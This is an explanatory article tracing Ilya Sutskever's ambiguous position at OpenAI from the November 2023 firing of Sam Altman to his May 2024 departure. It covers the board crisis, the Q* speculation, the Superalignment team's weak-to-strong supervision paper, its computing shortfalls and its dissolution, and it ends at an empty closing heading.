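# Ilya Sutskever's unclear role at OpenAI, November 2023 to May 2024

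## Sutskever's part in the November 2023 crisis and how his job was left undecided

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015 and was its chief scientist, the senior research post, until May 2024. On 17 November 2023, he and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted the decision and joined nearly all of the staff in demanding Altman's return. By 22 November, Altman had a deal to come back. Sutskever kept his title for almost six months after that, but OpenAI would not say what his job now was, and the press described him as being in limbo. The uncertainty about his role arose from this crisis and from a few lines that Altman wrote to the staff a week after it ended.

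### Chief scientist, director and co-lead of Superalignment

Sutskever was well known before OpenAI existed. In 2012, as a doctoral student in Toronto, he worked with Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, to build AlexNet, an image-recognition network that led much of the field to take large neural networks seriously. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, recruited him from Google. By autumn 2023 Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, sat on its board of directors, and led its Superalignment research team with Jan Leike.

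The board seat gave Sutskever the most formal power, because OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up the company, OpenAI LP, to take investors' money. OpenAI (2019), a post Sutskever wrote with fellow co-founder Greg Brockman, explained the terms. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their stake for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Everyone who invested or worked there signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Investors could not simply vote the directors out, as shareholders of an ordinary company might, and even Microsoft, the largest backer, had no board seat.

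In March 2019 OpenAI's board had eight members. By November 2023 it had six: Altman, Brockman (the chairman), Sutskever and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University. Under the bylaws a majority of four could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. Sutskever gave the three outsiders the fourth vote they needed.

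In October 2025, Sutskever gave a deposition in Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited because it was not feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. The public did not know this in 2023. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports similar testimony from the trial.

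The Superalignment team was four months old when the crisis began. Sutskever and Leike announced it on 5 July in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. They wrote that existing techniques rely on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, search the trained model's behaviour and internal workings for problems, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical challenges and admitted that they might fail.

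Sutskever and Leike were to lead the team jointly, but they did not say in the announcement how they would divide the work. Leike was already OpenAI's head of alignment, and members of the existing alignment team were joining the team. Sutskever had made the subject his "core research focus", which is the clearest public description of what he was working on before the crisis.

OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" as of July 2023, over the four years. The promise did not cover anything OpenAI might buy later. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first with most of it in the final year. Half a dozen people said the team never got anything close to 20% under any interpretation.

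It is harder to say what the title of chief scientist meant in practice, and some of the uncertainty about Sutskever's job seems to be older than the crisis. When the directors dismissed Altman, they described Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as already leading OpenAI's research, product and safety functions. According to press reports during the crisis, Altman had reduced Sutskever's role that October. In a 52-page memo to the three outside directors, which he discussed in his deposition, Sutskever complained of Altman "pitting Jakub against Ilya". Jakub Pachocki was then the director of research and later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

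### The five days

Most of what the public first learned about Friday 17 November came from an account Brockman posted on X that evening, which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reprints in full. On Thursday night Sutskever texted Altman and asked to talk at noon the next day. Altman joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that the board was firing him and that the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman, and four minutes later sent him a link to another call, where Brockman learned that he was losing his board seat but could keep his job. The four directors had signed the papers on Thursday, and Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, had known about the decision since that night.

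The directors wrote in the statement OpenAI (2023) published that day that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. They gave no other public reason and no example. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before everyone else. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Pachocki and two other senior researchers. Sutskever defended the decision to the staff, telling them that the board had done its duty.

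Because Sutskever had made the calls, outsiders assumed he was the ringleader. Bloomberg's anonymous sources described a quarrel between him and Altman over how fast to turn AI into products and how to limit the harm it might do. Microsoft's executives had heard something similar. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) includes an email from the court record in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues on the Sunday that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss". Neither account quite matches the board's stated reason, which concerned Altman's candour rather than the pace of commercial work.

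Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night Sutskever told staff that Altman would definitely not return as chief executive, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them.

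By Monday morning Sutskever had changed sides. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X, adding that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) includes the full statement. Sutskever did not, however, withdraw the charge that Altman had been less than candid, or say that he would leave the board.

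The same morning, his name was on a letter from OpenAI's employees to its directors. The signatories accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, negotiating in bad faith and producing no evidence against Altman. They also wrote that the directors had told the leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes a further complaint that the board had replaced Murati within two days, against the company's interests. The signatories demanded that every current director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman get their jobs back, according to the text reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft soon.

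Sutskever had thus helped make the decision and then signed the protest against it, which demanded his own resignation along with those of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. None of the other three signed. At the time, people could only guess why he had signed. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, cited people who said that staff had pressed him all weekend to switch sides. Under oath in 2026, he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

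Published counts of the signatures differ because people kept signing through the day. Hetzner and Ivanova reported more than 500 on Monday morning, Maginative "over 737", and the Financial Times 747 of 770 employees (about 97%) by the end of Monday. Murati was among the signers.

The three remaining directors held out through Monday. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new initial board (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). Its members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. As 404 Media pointed out, only D'Angelo had also sat on the board that dismissed Altman. Sutskever lost his board seat under the deal he had been pushing for. In its short announcement, OpenAI did not mention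 his other two positions.

### The company post of 29 November

The deal became official a week later, on Wednesday 29 November, when OpenAI published two messages, one from Altman and one from Taylor, that staff had received that afternoon. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) reported them the same evening. Altman wrote everything the post says about Sutskever. Sutskever contributed no message, so even where Altman writes "we" in the passage about him, readers have only Altman's account of where things stood.

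After a few lines on the new board, Altman began his thanks with Sutskever, whom he called "a guiding light of the field and a gem of a human being." He wrote that he harbored "zero ill will towards him" and that Sutskever would "no longer serve on the board". "We hope to continue our working relationship", he wrote, adding that they were "discussing how he can continue his work" at OpenAI.

The only firm decision in the passage was that Sutskever would no longer serve on the board. This ended one of his three roles, but it could already be inferred from the list of directors a week earlier.

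Altman wrote to the staff that he had "zero ill will" toward Sutskever, who had helped fire him twelve days earlier. Putting this in writing made it awkward for Altman to be seen punishing Sutskever, but it didn't commit him to anything specific. He could hold no grudge and still put someone else in charge of research. He also couldn't speak for the hundreds of employees who had threatened to resign over the firing.

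The last sentence was the least definite, expressing a "hope" rather than a plan. "Discussing how he can continue" suggests that both sides wanted Sutskever to stay, or at least that Altman wanted the staff to think so, but it also means that twelve days after the firing they had not agreed on what he would do. Altman did not say whether Sutskever was still chief scientist or co-lead of the Superalignment team, gave no date for a decision, and did not confirm that Sutskever would stay.

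Elsewhere in the post, Altman listed seventeen people by first name as the leadership team that was ready to run OpenAI without him. The list includes "Jan", presumably Leike, but not "Ilya". Altman wrote that his first priority was to advance the research plan and invest further in safety, and that he would work on this with Murati. He did not mention the chief scientist in that passage. He thanked Pachocki and the two researchers who had resigned with him for coming back "to move us and our research forward". In his own message, Taylor welcomed Altman, Murati and Brockman back together at the head of the company, but did not include Sutskever.

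I would not lean too hard on these omissions.

 

Altman's message is a letter of thanks rather than an organisation chart, and its list ends with "and many more". He conceded in it that he and Brockman had never worked out how to show their own partnership on such a chart. He also wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, which is true only if Sutskever was still on the staff. But Altman described other people doing the parts of Sutskever's job that he mentioned.

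Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023) reported the next day that Sutskever's future with the company "remains uncertain". Some later accounts were less careful. On 9 December, Mollman's *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever—the OpenAI chief scientist* (2023) ended its quotation of Altman's sentence with a full stop after "working relationship", leaving out the unfinished discussion about Sutskever's work. It also said that Sutskever backtracked after Altman returned, but he had posted his regret on the Monday, while the other three directors were still refusing to give way and nobody knew whether Altman would be back.

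## December 2023 to April 2024: press reports, company answers and online guesses

On 8 December 2023, nine days after Altman's message to the staff, Business Insider reported that Sutskever was in a state of limbo and had recently become "invisible" at OpenAI. Fortune relayed the report the next day in Mollman's *Elon Musk says Ilya Sutskever—the OpenAI chief scientist who helped fire* (2023). Anyone in the office could have noticed Sutskever's absence, but only a source close to him or Altman would have known how their talks were going. Futurism's *Ilya Sutskever leaves OpenAI* supports the claim about his absence, citing a May 2024 New York Times report that he had not been back to work since the crisis.

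An X user shared the article and suggested that Sutskever join Tesla. Musk, who runs Tesla, replied "or xAI", referring to the AI company he had started in March 2023. He called recruiting Sutskever for OpenAI in 2015 one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had, and "the linchpin" of OpenAI's success. But Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018, and his reply doesn't show that he knew whether Sutskever was free to move or wanted to.

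Also on 8 December, OpenAI added a note from Taylor to its 29 November post, announcing that he and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Until March, Sutskever would have had two good reasons to say nothing in public: he was a likely witness in an inquiry into a decision he had helped make, and his future depended on talks with Altman, whom he had tried to remove.

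National Post (2024) reported that Sutskever reposted a message from OpenAI on X in December 2023, the month his team published a research paper on controlling stronger models, and shared nothing more there until he announced his departure in May 2024.

### Altman's answers and the WilmerHale review

In January, Bloomberg's Brad Stone interviewed Altman at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild' and caught* (Pringle, 2024) reported that Altman objected to further questions about the five days. He asked whether people really wanted to spend their time on "the soap opera" instead of on what AGI would do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the human-level AI that OpenAI exists to build.) He told Stone that his immediate priority was to put a full board in place. Pringle still called Sutskever OpenAI's chief scientist.

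Altman's state after the crisis may explain some of the delay. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, an interview from March 2024, he described a "fugue state" that lasted a month, maybe 45 days, in which he drifted through the days and found it hard to keep running OpenAI. Forty-five days from his return comes to early January. So Altman, who had to settle Sutskever's job, was in poor shape during the first weeks, when it would have been most natural to do so. This doesn't explain the delay over the next four months.

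In early March the New York Times reported that Sutskever and Murati had both raised concerns about Altman before the firing. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's* (2024) summarises the story. The Times's sources said that Murati and Sutskever had complained of manipulative behaviour and a toxic working environment, and that directors feared the two would leave and other talent would follow. Murati replied that the sources were former directors who wanted a scapegoat. She wrote that she had given the board feedback when it asked, but only what she had already told Altman, and that she had fought the firing "aggressively".

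Sutskever answered through a lawyer, who denied that Sutskever had approached the board about Altman, according to *An OA update* (Gwern, 2024). Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, found the denial implausible.

Sutskever's later testimony, in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, largely supports Gwern's account. He says he discussed Altman with the three outside directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them his memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination." The denial is perhaps defensible on the narrow ground that the directors had requested the memo. But if Gwern's paraphrase is fair, anyone who relied on the denial in March 2024 would have badly underestimated Sutskever's role.

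OpenAI announced the outcome of the WilmerHale review on 8 March. The lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary. WilmerHale concluded that the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, and not because the directors were worried about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman returned to the board, and three new directors joined it. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm's review rips*, pointed out that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

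OpenAI also did not mention Sutskever anywhere in the announcement. WilmerHale's assignment was to examine the removal of Altman and Brockman, and it judged "the prior Board" as a whole. The board used the findings to confirm both men as OpenAI's leaders, but announced nothing about the job of Sutskever, a former director who still worked at the company.

Reporters described Sutskever's status differently. Gerut wrote that he "remains with the company", without saying in what role. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman hints at new AI model* described him as still in discussions about staying. Both could be true, but neither writer cited a source. In *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Altman's written statement on the review also left Sutskever out, and thought it would have been the right place for a conciliatory gesture.

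When reporters asked about Sutskever at a press conference that month, Altman said that he loved him and believed that Sutskever loved OpenAI, National Post later reported. He added, "I hope we work together for the rest of our careers." His answer did not make clear whether Sutskever was doing any work.

Sutskever's view of the review became public only through his deposition. He testified that the lawyers had interviewed him, though he no longer remembered the firm's name, and that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he questioned the integrity of the investigation, he replied, "At this point, I was too removed from those procedures," and agreed that he could not evaluate it either way. It isn't clear whether "at this point" meant early 2024 or the day of the deposition. If he meant 2024, the company's chief scientist had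 no part in its main corporate business that winter apart from his interview.

Sutskever's testimony agrees with the published summary on the facts. WilmerHale found that the directors had moved too fast and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

Outside critics doubted that the review could settle much. Gwern had heard that the investigators were not offering confidentiality and were looking only at the firing. Mowshowitz similarly complained that an employee with something damaging to report about Altman would have had to do so without protection. This is a fair objection to treating the review as clearing Altman, but a weaker one to its finding about the old board's motives, because the lawyers could learn those from the directors themselves.

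Just before OpenAI announced the result, Gwern gave a 90% chance that Sutskever would leave or take a clearly diminished role by the end of 2024. Gwern showed no knowledge of the talks with Altman and was reasoning from public signs. Sutskever had hired a lawyer and was silent, even when OpenAI unveiled Sora, its video generator, in February. Altman had become more talkative online, and Gwern read this as a sign that he had won. Sutskever announced his departure less than ten weeks later.

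Altman spoke about Sutskever at greater length with Fridman. "I don't have anything I can say about his plans right now," Altman said, adding that this was a question for Sutskever. He said he hoped they would work together for the rest of his own career. When Fridman asked why Sutskever had been so quiet, Altman again declined to speak for him.

Unlike in his November message, Altman mentioned no discussions about Sutskever's future, and he treated the plans as Sutskever's alone. In hindsight, his answer looks like a hint that Sutskever might leave, though Altman may have been tired of the question. In the same interview, he said the crisis had made him trust people less by default, a change he disliked, but he did not connect this with Sutskever.

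### "Where's Ilya?"

People outside the company had been asking the question in public for some time. In *Wheres Ilya?*, a thread on OpenAI's own user forum, one user asked whether Sutskever was gone. The others had little to go on except Altman's November message. One pointed out that plenty of people work at OpenAI without sitting on the nonprofit's board. Another argued that it was reasonable to assume his employment had not changed, since nobody had announced a departure. That assumption turned out to be correct, but somebody also remarked that not many colleagues "have just fired you", which helps explain why it felt shaky.

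By March, Sutskever's unclear role had become a running joke. Analytics India Magazine illustrated its article *Ilya Sutskever* with a missing-person poster and described memes that portrayed him as OpenAI's "hostage". Fridman jokingly asked Altman whether Sutskever was being held in a secret nuclear facility, then a regular secret facility, then a nuclear facility that wasn't secret, and Altman said no each time.

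OpenAI could have ended the jokes by saying what its chief scientist was working on, but in four months it had not done so. Altman did tell Fridman that he had recently been at a dinner party with Sutskever, so the two were at least on social terms. Analytics India Magazine took the interview as confirmation that Sutskever was well and still employed, then repeated the December report that he had become "invisible" at the company. It also speculated, without a source, that he might move to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because he had once worked at Google and was interested in responsible AI.

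### "What did Ilya see?" and the Q* theory

The other catchphrase is slightly older and makes a bigger claim. Late on Thursday 23 November 2023, California time, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" Musk answered a few hours later, "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam. What was it?" *Elon Musk warns 'something scared' OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever as CEO* (Mollman, 2023) reported the exchange that Saturday.

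Neither Andreessen nor Musk gave any sign of having inside information. Andreessen had ridiculed the "doomers" who fear AI. Musk had been warning about AI for years and now owned a competitor of OpenAI. He kept returning to the subject, and at the New York Times DealBook summit he argued that Sutskever had "a strong moral compass", so if Sutskever had wanted Altman gone, the world ought to know why. That is a reasonable case for disclosure, but it doesn't show that the reason was a frightening AI system, since people with strong moral compasses also object to colleagues who mislead them.

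What Sutskever had seen may already have been in the news. Earlier that Thursday, Reuters had reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board to warn of a new AI that could threaten humanity. After Reuters contacted OpenAI, the company acknowledged a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") in an internal email. Some staff thought Q* might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. It reportedly did well on basic mathematical tests, which suggested some ability to reason, whereas ChatGPT was better at predicting plausible text.

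The theory linked these reports to Altman's firing. It held that the board had been warned about a dangerous discovery and that Sutskever, as a board member and chief scientist, must have known what it was. He then helped to fire Altman, the board would not say exactly why, and he disappeared from view. To someone who already believed that AGI was close, these events seemed to fit the theory.

But the links between these events are guesses. Sutskever may well have read the letter addressed to the board, but Mollman's account of the Reuters story doesn't connect it with his vote. A system that passes basic mathematics tests could be an exciting research result without being a threat to anyone. His silence could also have more ordinary explanations, including the investigation and the lawyer.

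Helen Toner, who had voted for the firing and knew the directors' reasons first-hand, gave the most direct reply. Soon after leaving the board, she told the Wall Street Journal that the decision "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust", a remark that Mollman quoted in December. WilmerHale, working for the board that replaced hers, came to the same conclusion in March. Toner and the new board disagreed about whether Altman should run OpenAI, so their agreement on why he was fired is some evidence that the explanation is correct.

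Altman's denial is weaker evidence. When Fridman asked him what Sutskever had seen, he replied, "Ilya has not seen AGI. None of us have seen AGI." Altman had an obvious interest in calming people, and he was answering the most extreme version of the theory; Sutskever could have been alarmed by something well short of AGI. Analytics India Magazine reported that Altman also complained to Fridman about leaks and said OpenAI was "not ready to talk" about Q*. Musk had by then sued OpenAI, partly on the ground that Q* had a strong claim to be AGI.

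The sworn testimony of 2025 is stronger evidence against the theory than anything Altman told Fridman. On the first page of his memo to the directors, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He had also long been considering Altman's removal, so a sudden fright in November is an unlikely cause. As far as the record shows, Sutskever mainly saw Murati's evidence about how Altman treated his senior staff. He may still have worried privately about the research. Altman told Fridman that Sutskever took the safety of AGI very seriously and was one of the people Altman had talked to most about it.

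The catchphrase continued to circulate after the replies, and by May 2024 it was a common refrain among people who follow AI, according to Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman's chiefs follows Ilya*. Hetzner thought that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in April, had added to the worry by saying he resigned because he had lost confidence in the company. But his complaint was about OpenAI, and he could have made it even if no one had discovered anything.

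## Who led the Superalignment team during those months

Sutskever and Leike both led the Superalignment team in name until they resigned in May 2024, but Leike seems to have led it without Sutskever from late November 2023. The most direct evidence is in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). People familiar with the team's work told Kahn that Sutskever had no access to that work after Thanksgiving, 23 November, and played no part in directing the team.

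Some reports said Sutskever was still co-leading the team remotely, but others contradicted this. A commenter in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a May 2024 forum thread, repeated a version of the remote-work account, writing that "as far as I know" Sutskever had stayed away from the offices but kept working. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) cites a source saying he had stopped working from the San Francisco office, which is consistent with both accounts.

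Kahn's sources are the better evidence, because people close to the team would have known whether one of its leaders could see its work. But they were anonymous and not entirely impartial, because they partly blamed the team's troubles on losing Sutskever.

Nobody outside OpenAI had their account in December 2023. What outsiders had was a research paper with Sutskever's name on it.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

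The team released its first paper on 14 December, four weeks after Altman's firing. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) examined how people might supervise an AI system much smarter than themselves, the problem OpenAI had founded the team to solve. No such system existed yet, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the smarter AI.

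First they trained a small model, roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on the correct answers to a task. They had it label new examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained GPT-4 separately on correct answers to find the best score it could reach. They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model's score and that best score GPT-4 closed when trained on the small model's labels. For example, if the small model scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on its labels scores 75%, and GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90%, then GPT-4 has recovered half of the gap.

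GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on a set of 22 language tasks, rather than just learning to copy the small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the small model's labels. The figure rose to nearly 80%, which brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. Their explanation is that a large model has already learned a good deal about these tasks from its earlier training, so the labels only have to draw that knowledge out.

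The method did much worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, training on the smallest supervisors' labels recovered almost nothing. On reward modelling, predicting which of several chatbot answers people will prefer, the simple version recovered only about 10%. This was the most discouraging result, since reward modelling is a step in how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. None of the improvements worked on every task, and Burns and colleagues called them proofs of concept rather than methods anyone should deploy.

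They also gave two reasons why the real problem could be harder than their version. A future model trained on human writing may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas nobody had trained GPT-4 to imitate small models. GPT-4's training text also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks, which would make its knowledge easier to draw out than abilities no human has shown.

### What the credits say about Sutskever

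Ten of the paper's twelve authors have an asterisk, which a footnote explains as "Primary authors". The two without one are Leike and Sutskever, so Gizmodo's *Ilya Sutskever’s Team at OpenAI Built Tools to Control a Superhuman AI* was wrong to call Sutskever "a lead author". (It also misreported the result, saying that small models had trained large ones more accurately than humans do. In the paper, GPT-4 did better with correct labels than with a small model's.) The last seven names are in alphabetical order, so Sutskever's place second to last doesn't show that he was the senior scientist, though many research papers reserve that place for the senior scientist.

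But the missing asterisk doesn't show that Sutskever was absent. Leike doesn't have one either, and he was still running the team. Managers who guided the research without doing most of the experiments could expect to be credited this way. Much of the work must also have been done before the crisis, given how many experiments the paper reports. Sutskever could therefore have earned his authorship by mid-November and done nothing after that.

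The announcement on the company's website, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), does separate the two leaders. Leike is second among its eight authors, while Sutskever is one of thirteen "contributors". The list looks like a record of who helped with the announcement rather than a sign that Sutskever had been demoted. Three of the paper's primary authors, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet and Manas Joglekar, are also only contributors to the post, and so is Brockman, who isn't an author of the paper. At most, the list suggests that Leike worked on the text and Sutskever did not.

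On the day of the release, Leike thanked Sutskever for "stoking the fires" and credited others with "moving things forward every day". Gizmodo wondered whether Sutskever had started the project but not been around to finish it. That question is a better guide to his position than the article's headline, which called the team his. Still, a chief scientist who also sat on the board probably wouldn't have worked on experiments every day even in a quiet month, so Leike may have been describing how the two had always divided the work, with Sutskever providing ideas and encouragement.

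The paper contains a trace of those ideas. Burns and colleagues tested a method called bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises a larger one still. They cite Leike and Sutskever's July announcement as one of several earlier sources for it. Bootstrapping helped with chess, but it made little difference on language tasks and no difference on reward modelling.

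OpenAI continued to credit Sutskever after the paper came out. A commenter in the May 2024 thread pointed out that the company listed him under "additional leadership" for GPT-4o, which it released the day before he announced his departure, but couldn't tell whether he had worked on it in those last months. OpenAI's credits show that it still recognised his contribution, but they are poor evidence of what he was doing at the time.

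### The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

The team was in an awkward position after the crisis. Sutskever had helped fire Altman, and some of the others had apparently not joined the demand for his return. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* checked a copy of the staff letter with 702 signatures and did not find Leike or two other team members, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders. Three people from outside the team who later left OpenAI, including Daniel Kokotajlo, were also missing. The copy was not the final version, so any of them could have signed later. Sutskever did sign, but Leike, who led the team with him, may never have done so.

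In spring 2024, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, both primary authors of the December paper, for allegedly leaking information. The Information first reported the firings, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, and described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. It could not say what they had allegedly leaked. By then Izmailov was working on reasoning, and a source told Bloomberg that OpenAI had moved him off the Superalignment team before he left the company. His dismissal is therefore weak evidence of a campaign against the team.

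Aschenbrenner's case is stronger, though it rests mainly on his own account. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises a podcast interview he gave that June. He said he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing far too little to stop foreign actors from stealing its models and research secrets. After what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to some directors, and the company's human resources department gave him a formal warning.

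The event that led directly to Aschenbrenner's dismissal came several months later. He had shared a document about safety and security with outside researchers, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, and he replied that the company had already published a similar timeline. According to him, OpenAI said it was firing him, instead of warning him again, because of the earlier memo.

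He also said that a company lawyer had asked what he was doing during the crisis and whether he and the Superalignment team were "loyal to the company". OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, which also reported that he had not signed the staff letter. If he remembered the questions correctly, somebody at OpenAI doubted the whole team's loyalty months after the crisis. This is the most specific sign that the team suffered for what Sutskever had done in November. But sharing a document outside the company may have broken its rules, and nobody has published the document, so others cannot judge.

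### Refused requests for computing power

The team was meanwhile short of the computing power that OpenAI had promised it. According to Kahn, OpenAI reviewed each team's budget every quarter, and researchers with a new project could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Management routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

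A team member similarly told TechCrunch, whose report OODA Loop reproduced, that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised computing power, and that this kept the team from doing its work.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's shortage of computing power became worse after the crisis. Another disagreed, saying that the team had been short from the start. The shortage could have existed from the start and still worsened later, but the sources differ on how much the crisis had to do with it, and no one has published figures that would settle the matter.

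Kahn's sources said Sutskever's absence would have hurt the team because he had been the only member with enough political capital to win arguments about its computing allocation. Leike could direct the research without him but evidently couldn't obtain the chips for it.

### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, and Leike followed shortly afterwards with a post that read only "I resigned". Kahn dates Leike's resignation to Friday 17 May, the day Leike explained it. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike, after disagreements with the company.

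On Friday, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. For the past few months, he wrote, his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also complained that "over the past years" safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

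Sutskever's absence probably made the computing shortage harder to fight, and his resignation seems to have decided when Leike left. But his absence can't explain a disagreement that went back years, because for much of that time he was chief scientist, sat on the board and was available to argue for safety research. Leike also did not leave simply because Sutskever did. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI under its current leaders, while Leike wrote three days later that he was not sure the company was on course to solve the problems involved.

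Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". In a longer reply the next day, he and Brockman emphasised rigorous testing and close feedback. Kahn read this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the ones OpenAI was already developing.

That Friday, OpenAI also confirmed that Superalignment would no longer be a separate team and that its researchers would join other research groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, would become scientific lead for alignment, while Pachocki took over as chief scientist. According to Kahn, the company told the roughly 25 people still on the team about the change after Leike resigned. But OpenAI told Axios that the integration had begun "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024).

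If it had, OpenAI was already breaking up the team while both of its leaders still worked there, so their departures can't have been the original reason. The company had an obvious motive to present the change as a plan rather than a reaction to two embarrassing resignations. But the earlier date doesn't make the company look much better, because it means OpenAI was dismantling the team less than a year into a four-year programme.

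The case for the new arrangement was reasonable. Google and Meta had also spread safety staff among other teams, arguing that safety work should happen throughout a company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this argument but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. The critics wanted a dedicated team that could secure its own resources and be present when the company made decisions, although Superalignment had been a dedicated team and had not secured the resources.

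People kept leaving after the reorganisation. In August, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated their exits, and described them as "individually giving up".

Schulman left for Anthropic that same month. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety, while Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, prepared to leave, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). That September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit board's safety committee, as he explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Burns and colleagues had thanked him for advice on the 2023 paper.

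## His departure in May 2024 and what later reporting and testimony revealed

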